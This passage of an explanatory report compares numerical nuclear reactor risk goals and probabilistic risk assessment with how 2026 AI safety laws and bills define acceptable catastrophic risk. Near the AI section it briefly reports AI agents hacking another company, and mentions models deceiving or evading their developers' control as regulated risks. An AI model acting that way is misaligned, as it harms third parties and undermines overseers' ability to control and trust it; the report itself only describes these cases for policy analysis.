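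| Large early release | 10⁻⁵ | Benchmark in staff guidance |

In 2001 the NRC's staff asked the commissioners to add the core damage and large early release figures to the safety goal policy. The commissioners declined, so the numbers engineers use most often are still not official NRC safety goals.

### Judging a small change to a plant

The surrogate measures have had the most direct effect on decisions about changes to existing plants. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, describes how owners should use risk estimates when they ask to change the terms of a license. NRC staff consider both the plant's total core damage frequency and how much the change would increase it.

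| Increase in core damage frequency | How the staff responds |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year | Considers the change, unless the plant's total seems to be well above 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers the change only if the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Does not normally consider the change |

The guide applies the same scheme to large early releases, with every figure ten times lower.

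Suppose the owner of a plant wants more time to repair its emergency diesel generators while the reactor is running. The plant's core damage frequency is 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year. With one generator out of service, the reactor is more vulnerable to a power cut, and the frequency rises to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The new schedule would keep a generator out of service for 11 more days a year, or about 3% of the time. It would therefore raise the plant's average core damage frequency by 0.03 × (1.4 × 10⁻⁴ − 4 × 10⁻⁵) = 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

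This falls in the middle row of the table, and the new total of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ is below 10⁻⁴, so the staff can consider the request. If one core damage accident in ten leads to a large early release, the frequency of large early releases rises by 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁶, which also passes. A plant with a starting core damage frequency of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ would fail, because the NRC expects plants above 10⁻⁴ to propose only changes that don't increase risk.

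For approval, a plant that passes the numerical test must also comply with other rules and keep its layers of protection and safety margins, and the owner must monitor the effects of the change. The guide also calls for information on the combined effect of earlier changes, since twenty increases of 3 × 10⁻⁶ would take this plant from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴.

A regulator can often judge an increase in risk more reliably than the total. If the analyst has misjudged a risk that the change doesn't affect, the error is the same in the estimates before and after the change, so it cancels out of the difference. The NRC is extending this approach to other technologies. In June 2026 it issued *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation*, which does not depend on a particular type of reactor.

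### Why the goals do not define adequate protection

In 1990 the commissioners decided that adequate protection is a case-by-case finding about a plant and its site, and that the staff should use the safety goals to judge the NRC's regulations in general. For example, if fires caused a large share of the risk at many plants that complied with the fire rules, the goals would give the NRC a reason to revise those rules. Whether a plant meets the goals does not by itself determine whether it complies with the law or qualifies for a license.

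The commissioners' main reason was that risk estimates were uncertain. The estimates also described a plant's design better than its operation. The ACRS had wanted a separate objective for the quality of operation, but nobody had worked out how to measure it. The commissioners agreed that operation was vital to safety but not quantifiable in the same way.

The law gave them another reason for caution, because the NRC has to enforce adequate protection without considering cost. If adequate protection were defined as a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴, a new study that raised a plant's estimate from 9 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ would oblige the owner to fix or close the plant, even if the change was well within the margin of error. The ACRS had recommended the 10⁻⁴ figure in 1987 for "all but a few existing plants", so it evidently expected some plants to exceed that figure.

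But keeping the numbers out of the legal standard also had drawbacks. In 1990 the commissioners said that a sample of plants did better than the health objectives required, and that this might or might not mean the regulations were too strict. Because the goals had no legal force, an owner whose plant met them could not refuse a new requirement on that basis. Members of the public also could not cite a level of risk above which the NRC would have to act.

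The NRC could have dealt with much of the uncertainty by setting a legal limit well above the goal, as the ACRS had suggested in 1980. If the goal for core damage is 10⁻⁴ and the legal limit is 10⁻³, an estimate would have to be off by at least a factor of ten to put a plant that meets the goal over the limit. The regulator would still use its judgement for plants between the two figures.

### Britain's upper and lower limits

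Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has published numerical targets to help its inspectors apply the open-ended ALARP duty. Its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* gives most targets two values. A risk is normally intolerable above the "Basic Safety Level" and broadly acceptable below the "Basic Safety Objective".

ONR's yearly limits on the risk of death for an individual outside the site are 10⁻⁴ at the upper level and 10⁻⁶ at the lower. It has a separate target for accidents that kill 100 or more people, either immediately or eventually. The total frequency of such accidents should be below 10⁻⁵ a year at the upper level and 10⁻⁷ at the lower. This target is harder to meet for a reactor near a city than for the same reactor in a remote place, whereas the American health objectives can be equally hard to meet in both places.

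Between the two levels, ALARP can require an improvement that costs somewhat more than it is worth, as long as the difference is not gross. Suppose a plant has a 2 × 10⁻⁶ yearly chance of an accident that would kill 500 people and cause £50 billion in other damage. A £5 million filter would halve that chance for the plant's remaining 60 years, preventing 10⁻⁶ × 60 = 6 × 10⁻⁵ accidents on average. The expected benefit is 0.03 deaths prevented, worth £60,000 if the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, plus £3 million in avoided damage. The filter costs about 1.6 times that benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but the difference is hardly gross, so the owner would probably have to install it.

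Below the lower level, ONR's inspectors generally stop pressing for improvements, although the owner's legal duty continues. The targets are mostly guidance and do not replace that duty, so Britain also uses numbers alongside an open-ended standard. British inspectors, however, have a published figure for when risk is too high as well as one for when it is low enough.

The American objective for prompt death, 5 × 10⁻⁷, is half of Britain's lower level for an individual and one two-hundredth of its upper level. The two countries do not count deaths in exactly the same way, but the American goals are clearly closer to the British figures for acceptable risk than to those for intolerable risk. A law that banned everything above the American numbers would apply them much more harshly than the NRC intended.

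### A new reactor rule without a number

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that would suit any kind of advanced reactor. The existing rules assumed large water-cooled plants, so a company with a different design often had to ask for exemptions. A limit on risk to the public would apply equally well to every design. From 2020 the NRC's staff drafted new rules, known as Part 53, that would have required applicants to meet the two health objectives. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) explains that this would have made the objectives an explicit requirement for the first time.

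White's organization, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, had urged the NRC to choose a more flexible approach. He objects that an applicant could show compliance only with a detailed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the probabilities of the failures that lead to accidents. Some companies may have simpler evidence. If a small reactor contains so little radioactive material that even its worst credible accident would give people at the site's fence a low dose, the exact probability of that accident matters much less.

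The commissioners approved the proposed rule but rejected the requirement to meet the health objectives. They told the staff to let each applicant propose its own measure of overall risk, which could be the health objectives, core damage frequency or something new.

Critics with different interests then made similar complaints, according to the NRC's replies to public comments (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists called the requirement subjective and said it would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. Another commenter thought it unrealistic to expect a company to develop a new risk measure as part of a single application, when the NRC had needed many years to develop its own. A third wanted an "actual number set" for acceptable risk.

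The NRC kept the flexible version. The final text, in eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (2026), requires an applicant's risk measures to satisfy objectives that are "acceptable to" the NRC and "provide an appropriate level of safety", but gives no figure for either. The rule took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, and companies can still choose the older rules.

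The NRC had a good technical reason not to prescribe core damage frequency. In many molten salt reactors the fuel is already dissolved in hot liquid, so "core damage" may have no useful meaning. This objection does not apply to the health objectives, because radiation from any kind of reactor can harm people. The NRC replied that these objectives remain one acceptable approach, and that no single requirement decides whether a plant is "safe enough".

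Part 53 requires a measure of overall risk but lets the applicant and the NRC settle the limit. This suits unusual designs but makes licensing decisions harder to compare. If one company limits the chance of a large dose at the site boundary and another limits the average neighbor's risk of cancer, the NRC can license both without establishing which reactor is safer.

### The 2025 order and the push for fixed thresholds

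In May 2025, while the NRC was finishing Part 53, an executive order from President Trump told it to revise its regulations wholesale and, where feasible, to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" that would focus safety reviews on "credible, realistic risks". The agency has responded with a large proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The accompanying draft guidance would use fixed thresholds to separate the events that a plant's design must handle from more extreme ones, and would match the depth of analysis to the category. Plant owners could also use calculated risks to show that a change has no more than a minimal effect.

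A regulator that sets a frequency threshold for individual accidents still needs a safety goal to limit their total frequency. Suppose it requires only a lighter analysis for any accident with a frequency below 10⁻⁶ a year. A design might have 200 separate accident sequences, each with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Each would fall below the threshold, but their combined frequency would be 10⁻⁴ a year.

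The proposal would also allow reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. The health objectives would be little help with that assessment, because they do not depend on how many people live nearby.

The NRC has separately proposed to remove the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which is similar to Britain's ALARP. Nieh, the NRC's chairman, defends the change in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*. He points out that the dose limits for workers and the public would stay the same, and argues that fixed thresholds, with stronger protection as doses rise, are clearer than an "open-ended expectation" of further reductions.

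Fixed thresholds would probably be clearer, but people could lose some protection. If a worker receives a fifth of the permitted dose and a $500 shield would halve the worker's dose, the ALARA duty gives the employer a reason to buy the shield. Under the new system, the employer would have to buy it only if a threshold required it at that dose.

In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf criticize the loosening of established nuclear safety limits to supply AI data centers with electricity sooner. Nieh's reasons for reform include growing demand for electricity, national security, better science and decades of operating experience. As the AEC argued in *Maine Yankee*, a need for electricity does not make a reactor safer. If a country with a numerical limit nevertheless accepts more risk to get the power, it has to do so openly, by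 raising the limit.

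## How reactor risk is calculated, and how the calculations have fared

The NRC's benchmark for core damage is one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, which is too rare to check by watching one plant for 60 years. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate the frequency of core damage from the rates of smaller failures that happen often enough to be recorded, such as a pump not starting.

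### A small worked example

An assessment starts with an initiating event, which disturbs the plant and requires its safety systems to respond. In a much simplified plant, this might be a small leak in a cooling pipe that happens on average once in 100 years. Either of two high-pressure pumps can replace the lost water. If both fail, the operators can lower the pressure and use separate low-pressure pumps. This backup fails 5% of the time.

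A fault tree works backwards from a system's failure to its possible causes. In a system with two high-pressure pumps, each pump is out for maintenance 0.4% of the time and otherwise fails to start in 0.6% of attempts. Either problem disables the pump, so the analyst adds the two figures and gets about 1%. The system fails only if both pumps fail, so the analyst multiplies 0.01 by 0.01 and gets 0.0001.

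An event tree works forwards from the leak and branches wherever a system can work or fail.

| High-pressure pumps | Backup | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | Core safe | 0.01 × 0.9999 ≈ 10⁻² |
| Fail | Works | Core safe | 0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.95 = 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fail | Fails | Core damage | 0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

This leak therefore damages the core once in 20 million years. A real plant has about 20,000 safety components, and its analysts add up the frequencies of many such sequences, which start with leaks, power cuts, fires and other events.

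Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities is correct only if one pump's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Suppose both pumps draw water through the same intake, and debris blocks it in 1 emergency out of 1,000. The chance of losing both pumps rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, and the frequency of core damage rises elevenfold, to 5.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the low-pressure pumps use that intake too, a blockage also disables the backup. The frequency is then about 10⁻⁵, or 200 times the original estimate, although every pump is as reliable as before. When one event disables several components, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A third high-pressure pump would barely help, because it would depend on the same intake.

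### The first full study

Early estimates of reactor risk rested on expert opinion. In 1957 a government study found that a severe accident might kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around 1 in a million per reactor per year, though it conceded that nobody could ever establish the exact figure. In late 1971 its staff estimated that major core damage would happen once in 100 million reactor-years.

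In 1972 the AEC commissioned a proper calculation from a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some officials hoped to use it to prove that reactors were safe, according to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The work took three years and cost about $4 million. The resulting report, NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is usually called WASH-1400, after its report number.

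American reactors of the relevant types had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without melting any fuel. That record was too short to rule out an accident rate as high as 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, because even at that rate there would have been an 82% chance of seeing no accident in 200 reactor-years.

Rasmussen's team needed failure rates for individual parts, and the records for many of those were sparse too. The team used Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating an estimate with new data. For example, engineers who know similar pumps might expect 1 failure in 100 starts, and give that expectation the same weight as 100 observed starts. If the new pumps then start 100 times without a failure, the estimate falls to 1 in 200. If the engineers had given their expectation the weight of 1,000 starts, the estimate would fall only to about 1 in 110. With so few data, the estimate depends heavily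 on the engineers' judgement. The team gave each part's failure rate an uncertainty range, often a factor of 3 to 10 in either direction.

The team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, 5,000 times as often as the AEC's staff had estimated four years earlier. At that rate, there would be a 1 in 200 chance each year of a meltdown among the 100 reactors that the team expected the country to have by about 1980.

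To estimate the harm, the team analyzed 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather, and number of people nearby. It concluded that most meltdowns would cause no early deaths, and that 100 reactors would have an accident causing 1,000 or more early deaths about once in a million years. According to the summary, a meteor was equally likely to kill 1,000 people in an American population center. The summary also estimated an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident.

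### The Lewis review

These comparisons made the results look much more certain than they were. The summary did allow for probabilities up to five times higher or lower. For the accident with 1,000 deaths, that gives a range from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 5 million a year.

Analysts can easily make such a range too narrow. If each of three probabilities in a sequence might be three times too low, their product might be 27 times too low. Unrelated errors partly cancel, but errors from a shared assumption do not. The range also can't cover an accident the analysts never thought of.

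In 1977, after sustained criticism of the study, the NRC asked a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. According to the NRC's later account, the committee praised the method but called some calculations "indefensible" and objected to the "soothing tones" of the study's summary. It also concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated its error bounds. In January 1979 the commissioners accepted the findings, withdrew their support for the summary and told their staff to use PRA with caution, and one senior official recalled a "chilling effect".

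The industry disputed part of this verdict. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report from the utilities' research institute, argued that the study's numbers could be too optimistic by at most a factor of four, and were more likely too pessimistic. In 1990 the NRC published new median estimates for the two plants that Rasmussen's team had modelled, Surry and Peach Bottom, and both were lower than the originals. But the owners had since improved both plants and the analysts had better methods, so the new figures don't show that the original estimates were too high for the plants as they were in 1975. The old and new ranges also overlapped. A second calculation of the same kind is a weaker check than operating experience because it can repeat the first one's omissions.

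### Three Mile Island

Two months after the commissioners accepted the Lewis findings, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Maintenance workers had accidentally stopped the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of a misleading indicator, the operators thought the valve was closed, and they mistakenly cut back the emergency water the core needed. The containment building held, and the accident had negligible effects on health.

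Three Mile Island combined a small leak with a mistake by operators. No large pipe broke, although the AEC had built much of its safety review around that kind of accident. Rasmussen's team had calculated that large pipe breaks would damage the core far less often than small leaks, lost power, poor maintenance and operator mistakes, so the accident supported the team's view of which accidents mattered most. It didn't confirm the figure of 1 in 20,000, because one accident is compatible with a wide range of rates.

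The study couldn't have warned the plant's operators in any detail, because it modelled two plants from other manufacturers. A similar assessment of Three Mile Island would probably have identified the sequence as a major risk. Operators at other plants had already seen relief valves stick open in this way, but nobody had alerted the crew at Three Mile Island. The accident revived official interest in PRA.

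### Predicted and observed accident rates

The world's reactors have now run long enough to compare the predictions with the number of actual accidents. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, found in 2011 that 582 power reactors had operated for about 14,400 reactor-years and that 11 of them had suffered serious core damage, or one in about 1,300 reactor-years. The rate depends on what counts as an accident. It would be lower if the count left out the five reactors that owners repaired and restarted, or if it treated the three 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan as one accident because a single tsunami led to all three.

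| What is counted | Number | One in how many reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Every reactor with serious core damage | 11 | 1,300 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 9 | 1,600 |
| Only reactors that never restarted | 6 | 2,400 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 4 | 3,600 |

How to count accidents depends on the purpose. An insurer who must pay for every wrecked reactor needs to count Fukushima's three separately, but someone estimating how often a country will face a nuclear emergency should count Fukushima once.

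At a rate of 1 accident in 20,000 reactor-years, 14,400 reactor-years would produce an average of 0.7 accidents, with less than a 1% chance of four or more. All the counts in the table are therefore too high for that rate to apply to the world's reactors as a whole. However, Rasmussen's team estimated the rate only for American water-cooled reactors, and the worldwide count includes some early experimental types and Chernobyl, which had a very different design.

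The American record is a fairer test but a much less informative one. The United States has run roughly 100 reactors for about 40 years, or about 4,000 reactor-years, and has lost one large water-cooled core, at Three Mile Island. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one such accident would be 18%. The record is therefore consistent with the study, but also with a true rate of 1 in 2,000.

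Fukushima damages confidence in PRA more than the totals do. The plant's original design allowed for a tsunami of about 3 meters, but the one that hit was about 15 meters high. Engineers who assume the smaller wave can estimate every pump's reliability correctly and still fail to predict the accident. The flood also disabled emergency cooling at several reactors on the same day, and few fault trees include a common cause of failure on that scale.

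### Davis-Besse before and after

In 2001, engineers at a South Carolina plant found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a tube broke off, cooling water would pour out through the hole. The NRC asked the owners of similar plants to inspect their tubes by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. The owner of Davis-Besse, in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in March 2002. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order but then agreed to let the owner wait until mid-February, about seven weeks past the deadline.

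GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reconstructs the estimate behind the decision. NRC staff put the yearly chance that a tube would break off at 1 in 50, and the chance that this would lead to core damage at 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives a yearly chance of core damage of about 54 in a million. The seven-week delay was 13% of a year, so it should have added about 7 in a million, but the NRC recorded about 5 in a million.

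The GAO and the NRC then disagreed about whether that was acceptable. The staff had used Regulatory Guide 1.174, although it covers changes to licenses. Its limit is normally an increase of 10⁻⁵ a year. The GAO compared that limit with 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ and concluded that the plant had failed. The NRC (2004) replied that 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ was only an intermediate step in the calculation, because nobody had proposed to run the plant for a year without an inspection. Averaged over the year, it said, the increase was about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the plant passed. The NRC had a point, since the extra risk would last seven weeks rather than a year. But the GAO found that separate guidance on temporary changes suggested a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the NRC's figure.

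The estimate was also very uncertain, though it was given as a single figure. NIRS (2002), an anti-nuclear group, quotes an NRC staff assessment, made before the decision, that put the increase between 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, and the guide's limit falls within the range. Consultants to the GAO thought a proper analysis of the uncertainty would have left the estimate "of questionable value".

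When the plant shut down, workers found that boric acid in the leaking water had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the six-inch steel lid. The staff's calculation had not included corrosion. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold pressure, kept the water in, and it had bulged slightly and begun to crack.

The NRC later recalculated the risk at Davis-Besse using the plant's actual faults. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes the basic technique. If inspectors discover that a pump was broken for six months, analysts set its chance of working to zero for that period and rerun the model. At Davis-Besse, analysts had to estimate how likely the damaged lid was to give way. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) puts the chance of a large leak during the year before the damage was found at 3%, compared with a normal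 figure of 5 in a million.

The plant's owner had meanwhile found two other faults. Loose debris and unsuitable paint in the containment building could have blocked the sump, the low point from which pumps recirculate water after a leak. Both of the plant's "independent" emergency cooling systems depended on this sump. The high-pressure pumps could also fail if they drew in fibrous debris. In the NRC's standard model, the sump's failure probability was 5 in 100,000. For a large leak, the new analysis put the chance that debris would restrict the flow at 20%, and the chance that the pumps would then fail at 80%. Multiplying these by the 3% chance of a large leak gives 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048, or 4.8 in 1,000. Adding the other sequences brought the total to about 6 in 1,000.

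That is 1,200 times the 5 in a million that the NRC had accepted, but the later figure covers a full year and includes the sump and pump faults, so the two are not directly comparable. If the risk had been constant, seven weeks of it would come to about 8 in 10,000, or 160 times the earlier figure. The damaged lid alone, with the sump and pumps at their normal reliability, added more than 1 in 10,000 over the year. According to the NRC (2004), the later estimate ranged from the low thousandths to the low hundredths when analysts varied their assumptions.

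An estimate made before an inspection can also be reasonable even if the inspection reveals a much higher risk. If only one plant in 1,000 has a hidden defect that creates a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage, the average risk from that defect across all the plants is 6 in a million. The NRC argued that it had relied on the owner for accurate information, and that similar plants had leaked without corroding. It added that a shutdown in December would have revealed the same hole.

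But there had been warnings that this plant was not average. NRC inspectors at the site had seen that boric acid was on the lid and was clogging the air monitors, but had not recognized what this meant. The NRC also knew that French plants had found corrosion from similar leaks. The main failure was therefore what the analysts left out, and a more precise estimate of how quickly tubes crack would not have fixed it.

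### Whether PRA made plants safer

Supporters of PRA point to how much American reactors improved after regulators and owners began to use it. In the early 1980s, plants produced about 55% of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year. The figure later rose to nearly 90%. Emergency shutdowns, which had happened a few times a year at each plant, fell by about 75%.

Maintenance is the most plausible link. After the NRC adopted a maintenance rule in the 1990s, owners used PRA to identify the equipment whose failure would add most to the risk. They could spend more time on a valve that appeared in many accident sequences and less on one that hardly affected the risk. Plants became more reliable and many owners saved money, although the industry had opposed the rule.

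Other changes could have produced much of this improvement. Crews gained experience with their plants, and engineers found and fixed early design faults. Utilities started no new reactors after 1978, so the rules had time to settle. Operator training improved after Three Mile Island, and some of the older and smaller plants closed, which raised the fleet's average. Owners also had a strong financial reason to avoid shutdowns, because a nuclear plant saves little on fuel when it stops. All of this happened across the country at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of similar plants without PRA. PRA probably helped owners decide where to focus their work, but nobody can say how much of the 75% fall it caused.

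Regulators have been slower to relax rules that PRA suggests are excessive. In 2002 an industry group asked the NRC to stop requiring plants to prepare for the sudden break of their largest pipe. No such break had occurred in about 2,500 reactor-years of operation. Concern about layers of protection, and later the Fukushima accident, delayed and weakened the proposed change. The NRC dropped it a few years later because of budget cuts. Plants must still meet the old requirement.

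### Ranking weaknesses and estimating total risk

PRA is generally more reliable for ranking a plant's weaknesses than for estimating its total risk. In the simplified plant, the shared intake causes nearly all the core damage. If leaks happen ten times as often as the analyst thought, the total risk is ten times higher, but the intake is still the first thing to fix. The ranking changes only if the analyst has badly misjudged how likely the intake is to fail compared with the pumps.

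Some critics have accepted PRA for finding weak points in a design but dismissed the total as meaningless, because it depends on so many judgements. But a ranking of those weak points can also be wrong if the calculation omits something important. At Davis-Besse in 2001, the calculation didn't include corrosion of the lid, so corrosion could not rank high.

Critics also object to what plant assessments deliberately leave out. The Union of Concerned Scientists complains that they consider only damage to the core, although used fuel in storage pools is also a serious hazard. Rasmussen's team had judged a release from used fuel unlikely and comparatively small. Davis-Besse's own baseline of 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year excluded external events such as earthquakes. A regulator who compares such a figure with a limit on total risk leaves part of the risk out of the comparison.

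Defenders reply that officials make decisions about total risk whether or not they calculate it. The AEC licensed reactors while its staff believed that core damage had a 1 in 100 million chance of occurring, and the first detailed calculation put the chance 5,000 times higher. Writing a calculation down also lets outsiders find errors in it. The GAO's consultants could see that the staff had left out corrosion because the staff had listed the factors it multiplied, but the agency kept no record of the meeting where it decided to allow the delay.

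## What AI laws, bills and company policies require in 2026

The AI safety laws of the European Union, California and New York set no maximum probability for a catastrophe. They mostly require developers to write their own safety rules and follow them. Several bills in Congress would go further and let the federal government stop a model, but they also describe the acceptable risk in words.

### Laws that leave the limit to the developer

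The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Under the Code, the developer sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, and goes ahead with a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable". The criteria must refer to what the model can do, and may also include estimates of risk.

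This resembles the NRC's new Part 53, which lets a reactor company propose its own measure of risk. But the NRC must accept the measure before the reactor can run, whereas a European developer can release its model without prior approval. The European Commission can object later and order the developer to withdraw the model. One developer might call the risk acceptable if its model can't help a novice make a pathogen, and another if its model can't help a trained biologist make one. The Commission would have to judge both criteria without a common scale.

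California's legislature first tried an open-ended duty. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms and barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing one. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

Reasonable care is a term from negligence law. Some American courts interpret it with a test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, which requires people to take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. If a $30 million filter cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 1% to 0.5%, it prevents an expected loss of $50 million, and the developer should install it. If the filter only cuts the chance from 0.1% to 0.05%, it prevents an expected loss of $5 million, and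 the developer doesn't have to install it. The duty therefore depends on a probability that the law doesn't specify. A jury would usually have to estimate that probability after an attack, when the attack would probably seem more predictable than it did beforehand.

SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, has no such duty. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The developer chooses the thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" and must describe them in the framework.

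SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A court could read "material" as a probability of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. The harm must also come from a single incident, so if criminals used a model in ten separate attacks that each killed 40 people, no attack would reach the threshold.

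The law gives developers a reason to be vague. If a company promises to withhold any model scoring above 60% on a pathogen test, it clearly breaks its framework by releasing one that scores 65%, but a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

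SB 53 also requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, which limits what the state learns from near misses. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, in summer 2026. California does not count such an incident as a loss of control if nobody is hurt, although the developer might have to report it on other grounds, such as the model deceiving its developer.

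New York's legislature originally passed a stronger standard in the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, drops that ban and largely follows California's law. Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315, which OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) groups with the other two because all three share the same core requirements.

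*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds four recurring measures: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation. A developer could take all four measures whether the remaining yearly risk to the public was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

### How the FRONTIER Act defines acceptable risk

The leading federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes closer to a calculation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the US House of Representatives in July. It uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, but it also defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the "probability and magnitude"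 of both.

This test permits more risk from a more useful model. If a model has expected benefits of $20 billion a year and could contribute to a catastrophe costing $100 billion, its benefits outweigh the risk as long as the yearly chance of the catastrophe is below 20%. If its expected benefits were $1 billion a year, the chance would have to be below 1%. Neither the definition nor the sponsors' summary of the bill sets a maximum risk. American nuclear law, by contrast, has a mandatory level of safety, called adequate protection, which the NRC must enforce whatever it costs the owner.

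The definition also compares total benefits with total risk, so it can fail to require cheap improvements. If the first model has a 5% yearly chance of causing the catastrophe, the expected loss is $5 billion. A $10 million filter that halved the chance would prevent $2.5 billion of it. But the model's $20 billion in benefits already outweigh the risk, so its mitigation is "acceptable" without the filter, whereas Britain's ALARP duty would require the filter.

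The case for counting benefits is reasonable. A fixed limit on risk could block a model that speeds up medical research, even though the model might save more lives than it endangers. Judge Williams made a similar point about nuclear power in an energy shortage. An upper limit on risk, combined with a duty to take cheap precautions, would address both problems with the definition and still let benefits count below the limit.

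The bill would leave most of this weighing to private verifiers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization" to assess them at least every six months. Each verifier would propose its own methods, which a new under secretary of commerce would have to find adequate before licensing the verifier. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, praises the bill for setting "one public standard" without writing a particular test into law.

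Verifiers could still differ widely on how much risk a model's benefits justify, and developers would have a reason to hire the more lenient ones. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring the under secretary to revoke a verifier's license if the models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Catastrophes alone would rarely reveal that a verifier was too lenient, because a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing one would have about a 90% chance of causing none in ten years.

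The under secretary could make the standard more precise. The bill requires regulations within 180 days on the minimum content of safety frameworks, including the developer's "risk thresholds". The sponsors use that phrase for thresholds that identify dangerous capabilities, but a regulator could also try to require a probability. An agency can add numbers to an open-ended statute, as the NRC did with its safety goals, although those goals never became binding.

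Congress has not passed the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By December, Trahan was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original would override state laws on the same subjects, while the new version would override only the less strict ones.

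Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) finds no clear consensus on which core ideas could become law. President Trump, who has resisted measures that might slow the industry, could also veto a bill.

### Other federal proposals

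Anthropic's draft bill has the same severity thresholds but a narrower test. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's control.

Baker Botts's account of the draft describes the risk as "near-term", while CNA's describes it as "imminent". The difference is important because if a model helps a group that needs another 18 months to build a weapon, the risk may be near-term but is hard to call imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

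Some Senate negotiators want a "duty of care" for AI firms, which would resemble California's vetoed bill. Unless they define the duty in detail, judges and juries would decide what care was reasonable. A company could be liable for a harm too small to meet the other bills' severity thresholds, but it would learn what the duty required only as courts decided cases.

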